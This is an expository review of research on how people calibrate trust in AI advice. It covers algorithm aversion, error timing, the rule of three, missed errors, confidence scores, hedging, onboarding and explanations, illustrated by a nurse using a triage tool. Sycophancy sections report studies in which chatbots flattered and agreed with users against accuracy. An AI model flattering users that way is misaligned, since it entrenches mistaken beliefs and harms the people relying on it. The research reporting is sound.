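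The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for other people's. Somebody who first guessed 183 pounds would have ended at 174 with the algorithm's advice and at 177 with other people's. Participants also gave the algorithm more weight when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

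Professional experience reduced this willingness to listen. In another experiment, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Among people who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than members of the public because they mostly ignored it. The two groups also differed in age and sex, so expertise may not account for the whole difference.

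People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still trust it too little. In a further experiment, some participants got advice from one randomly chosen person, and others from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. Participants would have been most accurate if they had moved halfway towards the single person's estimate (a weight of 0.5) and all the way to the average (a weight of 1). They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

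### Why the two findings are compatible

The participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier studies who had not watched the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. When the researchers repeated the airline task without showing anyone a forecast, 66% of participants chose the algorithm over themselves. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm. Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier studies therefore comes from comparing initial trust with trust after a visible failure.

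An algorithm's errors only partly explain why people avoid using it. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews recent experiments in economics and concludes that people avoid or favor algorithms depending on the circumstances. One circumstance is whether they can compare the algorithm with the alternative. Filiz and colleagues found that feedback reduced aversion in forecasting tasks as people learned how well the algorithm did relative to them. This is hard to reconcile with *Algorithm Aversion*, in which many participants saw that comparison and still turned away from the model. They saw only 10 or 15 forecasts, and a longer record might have changed their minds, but this is a guess.

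How much people value control also matters. Ivanova-Stenzel found that participants underused superior human agents as well as superior AI ones, which suggests that some people who seem averse to algorithms dislike handing over decisions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who also wrote *Algorithm Aversion*, support this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), where they found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

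People also overrate their own skill. Dargnies and colleagues found that managers often failed to delegate hiring decisions to a better algorithm because they thought they were better recruiters than they were, and that feedback on their own errors made them delegate more. This suggests that a nurse who overrules a triage tool too often may have learned more about the tool's mistakes than her own.

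People can also rely too much on an algorithm's advice. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Chevrier and colleagues in which people followed poor advice more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, and earned less as a result.

### When an answer is not what the user expected

After each forecast, Dietvorst and colleagues showed the right answer to the participants who were watching. In ordinary use, people often have to notice errors themselves. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) propose in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* that people do this through expectation violation, the sense that an output does not fit what they know about the case.

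In a 2022 online experiment, 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score for how well the applicant suited the job. Three of the scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low. After each rating, participants said how much they trusted the algorithm and whether they had expected its score.

Trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 after accurate scores and 2.53 after distorted ones. Participants' own ratings differed from the algorithm's by about 15 points out of 100 when it was accurate and 27 points when it was not. People therefore reacted to the errors, at least to ones this large. But they did not fully rely on even the accurate scores, and many would have rated applicants more accurately by copying the algorithm.

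The researchers then tested whether surprise could explain the loss of trust. Accurate scores raised trust by 0.44 points, but this effect fell close to zero (−0.01) after they adjusted for how unexpected each score seemed. On this analysis, accuracy affected trust only to the extent that people noticed something was off. Surprise explained less of their behaviour, accounting for about 5 points of the 12-point difference between their departures from accurate and distorted scores.

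The analysis has weaknesses. Participants answered one question about surprise and one about trust at almost the same moment, so both answers may simply express a feeling that the score looked wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues had also preregistered a different model and gave surprise its central role only afterwards. But the more basic point, that people need something to compare an output with, does not depend on the statistics. The participants had a CV and the nurse has a patient in front of her, but a patient who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom may have nothing to compare the answer with.

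### When the surprising answer is right

A surprising output may also be correct, and the user's expectation wrong. An experiment in the survey by Landrum and colleagues tested how people respond to such outputs. Participants read conversations in which someone asked for health advice. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and whether the advice on diet and chest pain was intuitive or counterintuitive. The counterintuitive advice was also accurate. For example, it recommended treatment for acid reflux to a person whose circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

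On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI advisers was not significant, even though the AI nurse was described as having specialised medical training. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, regardless of who gave it. Intuitiveness and source affected credibility about equally, but intuitiveness had the larger effect on whether participants thought the person should follow the advice.

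The penalty for counterintuitive advice was 0.20 points on diet and 0.48 on chest pain. The larger penalty may be rational. In the chest-pain case, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and an unnecessary trip to hospital does much less harm than an untreated heart attack. People may have rejected the counterintuitive advice as much because it was riskier as because it was unfamiliar.

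Participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the adviser as more competent when it was labelled an AI nurse (a correlation of 0.18), but not when it was labelled ChatGPT or a human nurse. This correlation is small and comes from an exploratory analysis. Landrum cautions in *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026), a news article about the study, that the cases were hypothetical and that participants did not use any AI tool. The results therefore concern first impressions of advice, which may change once people follow it and see what happens.

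### How the timing and severity of an error matter

Users can trust two equally accurate tools to different degrees. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a classifier that labelled 14 images. Participants imagined they were either looking for security risks for the military or protecting children from harmful images on social media. Most saw the classifier make one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake was severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point. A comparison group saw no mistakes.

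Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant said the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some participants who saw an early error said the correct answers afterwards won them over.

It makes sense for an error's severity to affect trust, because a severe error does more harm. The effect of timing is harder to justify. If a tool is not changing, 13 right answers and one wrong one are the same evidence in any order. A late error deserves extra weight only if the tool may have got worse, for instance after an update, and participants had little reason to suspect that in a session of about 14 minutes with a simulated classifier. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the effect of timing by arranging for a session to end on a success.

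The evidence on timing is not strong. In an analysis without the people who saw no errors, the effects of severity and timing were only just significant (p = 0.043 and 0.047), and the combined effect of a severe, late error was no longer significant (p = 0.08). In earlier research on robots, one study found that late failures did more damage, while another found that severe early failures did.

Freel and colleagues also conclude that people forgive severe late errors more readily on social media than in the military. They found significant differences between individual conditions only in the military setting. But the setting had no significant effect in the overall analysis, alone or in combination with severity and timing. With about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in the social media setting.

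All of these experiments were also short. The sessions in the studies of job applicants, health advice and image classification took about 12 to 14 minutes, and the laboratory sessions in *Algorithm Aversion* took 20. A nurse who has used a triage tool for six months has seen thousands of suggestions, so one more mistake may affect her trust much less than it would a newcomer's. She may also have stopped looking for mistakes. Workplace studies are closer to her situation, but they often measure outcomes other than trust. Irlenbusch cites one in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 15%, but this does not show how their trust in it changed.

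### Cues that raise trust without showing accuracy

People also judge a tool by how it presents its answers. In the experiment on job applicants, half the participants saw a bar chart showing how features such as grades and language skills had affected each score. When a score was wrong, the chart was wrong too. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the grade on the CV was above average. A careful reader could have caught the error by comparing the chart with the CV.

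Instead, participants who saw charts stayed closer to the distorted scores than those who did not. The charts also made them feel they understood the algorithm better, raising their average rating from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation can be convincing whatever it contains. They found this in an exploratory analysis and tested only one kind of chart, so other explanations may work differently.

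In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy too, because a language model can write a false answer as smoothly as a true one. A confident tone is informative only if the system sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Designers of confidence displays try to achieve this.

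A human-like manner can also change how people respond to an AI tool. In a field experiment that Irlenbusch describes, a truck-sharing platform used a voice chatbot to contact drivers. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI, the drivers' response rate fell by 11%. Vocal fillers, the equivalent of "um" and "er", offset some of the loss by making the chatbot seem more like a social partner, but they are not evidence that the information in the call is correct.

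Warmth has the same limitation. Between people, it can be a sign of benevolence, one of the qualities Mayer and colleagues think people look for when deciding whom to trust. A chatbot's warmth mainly reflects how the provider trained it, and a kind answer about a drug dose can still be wrong.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. A system can be warm without being sycophantic, just as a doctor can be kind to a patient while telling him he is mistaken. It becomes sycophantic when it gives up a correct answer, or leaves out a necessary objection, to please the user.

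Irlenbusch cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic AI made people in conflicts with others more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A 2025 version of the paper also reported that participants trusted the sycophantic system more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiments on surprise and intuitive advice suggest why sycophancy could be so effective. People seem to notice errors partly because an output clashes with what they expect, and they find advice more credible when it fits their intuitions. A system that adapts its answers to each user's beliefs surprises them less often and seems right more often. If a man tells a chatbot that his chest pain is surely indigestion and it agrees, he has no reason to be surprised. If the pain then passes, he may count the conversation as a success,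 even though the chatbot would have agreed whatever the cause.

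## How much can a user learn about reliability from experience?

The man whose chest pain passed had one apparent success to judge his chatbot by, while the nurse has used her triage tool hundreds of times. If she treats that history as a sample, she can calculate an upper limit on the tool's error rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose the tool has made no mistakes in n uses. Let e be its true error rate, and assume for now that the uses are independent, so that a mistake on one patient does not make a mistake on the next any more or less likely. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − e)^n, which shrinks as e grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

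(1 − e)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so

e ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They stated it for samples larger than 30. For only ten clean uses, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

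A hundred uses without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate as high as 3%, and a single error in a hundred uses raises that limit to about 4.7%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free uses. At 300 suggestions a month, the nurse would need more than eight years, and someone who asks a chatbot one health question a week would need nearly 580.

The limit is the highest error rate that is still plausible given the record, and it is usually well above the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit as the estimate, to be cautious, can backfire in later decisions. In the earlier example of minor injuries, checking was worthwhile only if the tool erred in more than 2.5% of cases. After a hundred uses without an error, a nurse who took the 3% limit as the tool's error rate would check everyone. If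 she had instead started by thinking every error rate equally likely, she would now expect a rate of about 1% and would save time by not checking.

Researchers who test AI models face the same sampling problem. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), plain random sampling is too expensive for models that fail on only 0.1% to 0.01% of questions. The researchers instead concentrated their tests on the kinds of question where failures were likely, which worked because language models' failures follow patterns. Those patterns make an ordinary user's record less informative. If the triage tool fails mainly on feverish infants, using it for a thousand sprained ankles will not reveal the problem.

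The assumption of independence is also often doubtful. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same assumption and notes that it suits systems that effectively reset between tasks, as they do in benchmark tests. But in a long conversation, a chatbot that misunderstands an early question may get its next ten answers wrong for the same reason.

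### Errors nobody notices

The rule of three also assumes that the nurse would have noticed every mistake. If she notices only a fraction d of them, the upper limit on the tool's error rate rises to 3/(d × n).

Even experts can miss many of an AI system's errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to review an AI system's scores for 12 teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some scores, each at least two points off on a five-point scale, and counted only those that a viewer could verify from the video. The reviewers knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the sound scores.

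If the nurse caught 44% of the tool's mistakes, a hundred uses without a noticed mistake would be compatible with an error rate of 6.8%. False alarms would make the tool look less reliable than it is. With a tool that errs 3% of the time, a nurse who performed like those reviewers would count about 11 mistakes in a hundred uses, and only about one of them would be real. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so reviewers might judge plain facts more accurately.

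Outside experiments, nobody knows how many errors users miss. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations (plausible but false outputs). They found that 68% had noticed hallucinations, 18% had not, and 14% were unsure. The 18% may have had easier tasks or may have overlooked the errors.

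About half of the users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, and 31% said they had lost a lot of it. A few seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." The old answers had not changed, but the participant had learned that answers can seem correct and still contain errors. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the context. Their survey supports this, since many participants adjusted how much they trusted and checked answers to what was at stake. But it did not measure how reliable the tools were on the participants' tasks, so it cannot show that the adjusted trust was accurate.

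Trust can also reduce the number of errors that people find. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2025. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the tool. Suppose the nurse checks her first 100 suggestions and then one in ten of the next 900, and finds no errors. If she learns nothing from the unchecked suggestions, she has 190 observations, and her upper limit for the error rate is 1.6%. If she counts all 1,000 suggestions as error-free, she will put the limit at 0.3%.

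Of the same 890 people, 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. Kelley and colleagues warn that this lets through the errors that are hard to spot. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes a similar bias. The students mostly reported invented citations and facts, probably because those are easier to detect than flawed reasoning.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

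Users can discover many mistakes only from what happens afterwards. If the triage tool ranks a patient too low and he collapses in the waiting room, the nurse finds out within the hour, but she may never hear of the mistake if he goes home and a different hospital admits him later. Patients who consult a chatbot can also miss a correction if they don't then see a professional. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* describes a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, which found that about 42% of people who had used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional.

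Users also cannot easily tell from a good outcome whether the tool helped, because most never see what would have happened without it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised experiment that made this comparison. People without a language model had 1.76 times higher odds of identifying a relevant medical condition in a scenario than people who used one. No participant could have discovered this difference from their own session. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

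### Harder tasks and new versions

A user's experience with an AI system shows how reliable it is only on the kinds of tasks they have tried. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, the rate of hallucinated answers was 2.5% for commonsense questions and 93% for scientific ones. These rates are specific to the models and questions tested, but a user who had asked only commonsense questions would have had no warning of the higher rate on scientific ones.

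The nurse's hundred clean uses have the same weakness. If only five of them were on infants, her record on infants is compatible with an error rate of 45%.

Updates change the tool even when the task stays the same, so after Monday's update, the nurse's experience is with the old version. That experience remains useful if she has good reason to think the new version behaves similarly, but she can't just add the old uses to the new ones. If the update gave the tool a 5% error rate, she would need 59 uses to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one mistake, and she would still have to notice it. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can also replace it without the user doing anything, so she may not know that she should restart her count. Ryser and colleagues list the effect of software updates on trust among the open research questions.

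### Confidence in one's own checking

KFF (2026) polled 2,480 US adults on how confident they were that they could tell true health information from false when it came from an AI tool. Overall, 56% were very or somewhat confident. The share was 69% among those who used AI for health information at least monthly and 51% among those who did so occasionally or never. Practice may have made the regular users more confident, or confident people may be more willing to use AI. The poll did not test how well respondents could tell true information from false.

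In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) tested how well people could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's health advice. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, rashes and a child's fever. Ten answers were accurate and five were not. Across all responses, participants judged the accurate answers to be accurate 75% of the time. They rejected the inaccurate ones 58% of the time, accepted them 23% of the time and were otherwise neutral. Only 11% of participants accepted the inaccurate advice on heartburn, but 36% accepted the inaccurate advice on headache with disturbed vision.

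People who rated their own health literacy higher did not trust the answers significantly more or less than others did. The analysis compared average trust, so it does not show whether they were better at telling good answers from bad. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers themselves, without a clinician, and showed them in a fixed order. The experiment is therefore a rough measure of people's ability to judge answers, but it suggests that they can detect many bad ones and still accept a worrying number.

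In an older experiment, reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked people whether a doctor or an AI had written each of ten medical answers. Participants were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would produce. Their average confidence was around 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they were right or wrong. Identifying an author is a different skill from spotting an error, but in another part of the study participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid as doctors' answers.

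### Does use reveal an algorithm's quality?

Economists distinguish between experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge after using them, and credence goods, whose quality they can't judge even then. A restaurant meal is an experience good, while a car repair is often a credence good because the driver can't tell whether the old part needed replacing.

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, argued that advice from an algorithm can be like a car repair, whose quality the customer can't judge even afterwards. In their experiment, 1,263 people looked at 16 images. For each image, they guessed the number of dots, saw an algorithm's estimate, and guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edge and scaled that count up to the whole image. Because the dots were densest in the middle, its estimates were far too low. Participants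 who received neither an explanation nor the right answers moved towards the algorithm's estimate in every round and never learned to discount it.

Other participants saw which patches the algorithm had counted. They followed it less, but their guesses did not improve and may have got worse. Participants who instead learned the right number after each image also followed the algorithm less, and they guessed better.

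*Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), a revision of the paper, softens the claim and puts little weight on the idea of a credence good, because the result depends so much on the task. There are other reasons for caution. When people got no feedback, the algorithm's estimates were on average better than their own guesses in 14 of the 16 rounds, so it was sensible to give the estimates some weight. And feedback may have helped mainly by giving people a good starting point for the next image, which would not require them to learn anything about the algorithm.

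People may overvalue an algorithm even when they learn how it performed. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, sold participants advice on stock prices. Participants paid most for the algorithm's advice, although it was no better than advice from experts or peers, and they kept overpaying despite repeated feedback on its quality.

### What use cannot reveal

Some qualities of a tool do not show up in its answers. When a nurse enters a patient's age, vital signs and complaint, the ranking the tool returns looks the same whether the provider deletes the data that evening or keeps it for ten years and sells it. A tool with a serious security weakness also works normally until somebody exploits it, and perhaps afterwards.

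A user also sees little of how the tool treats other people. Biermann and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and co-authors examined an algorithm that advised doctors on which patients should receive more expensive care. It was biased against Black patients but not White ones. A White patient could have benefited from it for years without seeing any sign of a problem, and a Black patient who missed out would have seen only one decision and had nothing to compare it to. The nurse sees more patients, but she would need to record outcomes by group to detect such a pattern.

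The provider's incentives are just as hard for front-desk staff to see. A company may tune its tool to reduce missed emergencies or to make a demonstration go well, and the suggestions would be identical for most patients. If customers cannot tell the difference, a provider may spend less on testing without losing business. Biermann and colleagues warned in 2022 that organisations cannot generally rely on their own decision-makers for feedback about an algorithm's quality. Learning about any of these matters requires access to records, contracts or many people's results, which an auditor or regulator may have.

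### What users are well placed to learn

Users can detect a bad tool from experience much more easily than they can confirm that a tool is excellent. If the triage tool were wrong in 20% of cases, the nurse would have a 95% chance of meeting at least one mistake within 14 uses. At 10%, she would need 29 uses for the same chance. If she can recognise the mistakes, a week or two is enough to reject a tool that is plainly unfit for her ward. For low-stakes work, such as drafting a routine email, it may be enough to rule out an error rate above 3%.

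She also knows her own task. Her hospital may serve many patients who describe pain in another language, or her colleagues may use abbreviations that the tool misreads. A central test that did not include those patients or abbreviations would miss these failures. Her expertise helps her recognise them, as it did for the computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, who most often caught hallucinations in coding and technical topics.

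People can also learn where a tool works. Biermann and colleagues gave another 302 participants both an explanation and the right answers. The images alternated between ones the algorithm estimated badly and ones with evenly spread dots, which it estimated well. Participants followed its advice more closely on the evenly spread dots, and its success on those images did not make them trust it more on the others.

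The nurse can test the tool on past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows, instead of waiting for informative cases to arrive. She enters their details as they stood on arrival and compares the tool's suggestions with what turned out to be wrong with them. This removes the delay and most of the guesswork about whether a suggestion was right, and it lets her concentrate on the patients she worries about. If the tool made no mistakes on sixty infants, her upper limit for infants would fall from 45% to about 5%, provided that she did not pick only the easy cases. She can run the same sixty cases again after the next update.

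## What helps users rely on a tool only when it is right?

A nurse who has tested a triage tool on sixty infants knows roughly how often it fails on infants, but not whether it is wrong about the infant in front of her. Designers and employers have tried to help by displaying the tool's confidence, describing its weaknesses in advance, warning users, explaining its answers, or having users make their own decision before seeing the tool's. Any of these might make the nurse better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, or might only make her accept fewer of both.

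### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a tool's estimate of the probability that a particular suggestion is right. The scores are calibrated if suggestions marked 80% are right 80% of the time. To be useful, they must also be higher for safe suggestions than for doubtful ones.

In the earlier minor injuries example, an uncaught error takes up 200 minutes of staff time and a check that catches every error takes 5. If the tool is right in 96 of 100 cases and gives no confidence scores, the nurse should check all 100 suggestions, which takes 500 minutes, because the four errors would otherwise take up 800. Now suppose the tool marks 80 suggestions as 99% certain and 20 as 84% certain, and both figures are accurate. She can accept the 80, with an expected loss of 160 minutes to errors, and spend 100 minutes checking the other 20, for a total of 260. A tool that marked every suggestion as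 96% certain would also be calibrated but would save her no time. If it marked every suggestion as 99% certain, she would check none and lose 800 minutes to errors.

People do respond to such scores. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence label suited the advice on eight puzzles (high when the AI was right, low when it was wrong), was misleading on seven, and was medium on five.

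People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label suited the advice, and by 2 points when the label was misleading. The abstract gives these gains as percentages, but they are percentage points, so a gain of 20 from a starting accuracy of 30% would give 50%, not 36%.

The 20-point gain includes whatever the advice would have achieved without confidence labels, because every participant saw a label on every puzzle, so it does not isolate the benefit of showing confidence. The experiment does show how closely people followed the labels. Participants who were wrong at first usually accepted correct advice if it was labeled high-confidence and usually rejected it if it was labeled low-confidence. Wrong advice also persuaded more people when it was labeled high-confidence, although most of those who had been right at first still rejected it.

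Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading, but people who simply followed the labels would have produced much the same results. Following the label would have been right on only eight of the fifteen puzzles with a high or low label, so the labels were almost useless as a guide.

An earlier experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied calibration in the ordinary sense of how closely an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The 126 participants tried to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence differed between groups.

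| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in either direction removed more than a third of the benefit. Only about a quarter of the people with an underconfident or overconfident AI recognised the problem.

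In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three quarters now recognised a miscalibrated AI. But they trusted its answers less, although these were right as often as before, when they could have just adjusted its confidence scores up or down by 10 points. Their final results did not improve significantly. It therefore seems safer for a provider to correct the scores than to rely on users to adjust for them.

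### Uncertainty in words

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this with 404 people in September 2023. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

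People whose AI never hedged answered correctly 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those whose AI hedged in the first person. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. People without any AI did best, at 74.2%. The AI was wrong half the time, and people who had it did much less searching of their own.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. A breakdown of the results shows how this affected people's accuracy.

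| What participants saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| An AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| An AI that sometimes hedged: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| An AI that sometimes hedged: answers with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |

In the group that saw first-person hedges, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a better AI, random hedging would help only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. For an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lower people's accuracy by about 2 points, while hedging only the wrong answers would raise it by about 1. That gain may be an underestimate, because people might take hedges more seriously once they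 learned that hedged answers were more likely to be wrong.

The models behind such systems have improved greatly since 2023, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but users still need informative hedges. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise people's confidence. They also measured the gap between a language model's confidence in its answers and its users' confidence in them. Users tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, the gap narrowed and users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

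### Describing the tool's weaknesses in advance

Scores and hedges accompany each answer, but a hospital can also describe a tool's weaknesses during onboarding, before anyone uses it. A nurse who learns that the tool does badly with infants knows to check its suggestions for them.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested onboarding on 418 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw images of 15 skin lesions, each with an AI's estimate of the chance of melanoma, a reliability score for that estimate, and a map of the image areas that had influenced it. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, while three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction.

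Participants rated their trust in the prediction for every lesion and estimated its accuracy. Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. Only the warning about altered images had a reliable effect, and only on the ratings of individual cases. On those ratings, the group that received the warning differed significantly from the group without examples in only three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Confident and unconfident examples had indistinguishable effects.

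The warning may have been too general, because people learned from it that the AI was fragile but not which of the 15 predictions were wrong. A warning that the tool misses one in ten melanomas on dark skin, for example, would have directed them to particular cases. The experiment also measured people's ratings, not whether they followed the AI, so it cannot show whether onboarding changed their reliance.

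Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which lesions were melanomas. Different participants saw different sets of lesions, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's performance, while onboarding added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed the quality of the predictions they saw. But much of the 31% may come from how the gap is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at about 70%, the gap would still be larger for a set in which the AI was right half the time than for one in which it was right 70% of the time. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

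### Telling people to be sceptical

An employer that does not know where a tool fails can still tell staff to be careful with it. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), an article from Paderborn University, reports four experiments on this kind of instruction, with a total of 131 people.

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants sorted images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated ones. They worked alone first and then, at least a day later, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time, except during a stretch in the middle when its accuracy fell in steps to 45%.

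All participants read that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. Half also read that human intuition was a useful guide to those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The abstract reports that this instruction worsened performance, but performance hardly changed. The researchers again used d′, this time to measure how well people told the two categories of images apart, rather than to assess their use of the advice. With the AI's help, d′ rose by 0.85 in the group told to be sceptical and by 0.89 in the other group, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The discussion more accurately describes the result as no change with a small tendency to worsen. Only one of the four experiments pointed to a benefit.

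Sceptical participants gained slightly less from correct advice. They may also have lost slightly less to wrong advice, but that difference was too small to be sure of. This pattern would be expected if the instruction made people a little less accepting of all advice. Participants read the instruction only once, before they began. The article cites another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce over-reliance, so timing may matter.

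### Warning people about flattery

Warnings are harder to make effective when the system is sycophantic. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

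Participants saw one of three banners above the conversation, or none. The first banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third, the most explicit, also warned that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. Both warnings about agreement slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. This may be partly because people still felt just as understood by the chatbot.

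The title slightly overstates the evidence. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues decided to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. The most explicit warning met that standard for willingness to repair the conflict. For people's belief that they were in the right, the data did not rule out an improvement of about 0.2 from either warning. A warning may therefore make people slightly less sure of themselves, but the experiment gives no good reason to count on it.

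A company that measured only trust would have judged the warnings a modest success. But the man who asked a chatbot about his chest pain might read a warning banner, trust the chatbot less, and still go to bed believing he has indigestion.

### Explanations

An explanation can help if it gives the user something easier to check than the answer itself. If the triage tool shows that it ranked a patient as urgent because of a heart rate of 140, the nurse can look at the monitor and see that someone typed 140 instead of 104. A general statement that the tool considered the patient's vital signs gives her nothing to check.

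However, people often do not make the check, as with the faulty bar charts in the experiment on job applicants. Fregosi and colleagues describe earlier research in which explanations caused over-reliance by persuading people that incorrect advice was reliable. They also cite under-reliance, where an incoherent or irrelevant explanation led people to reject correct advice.

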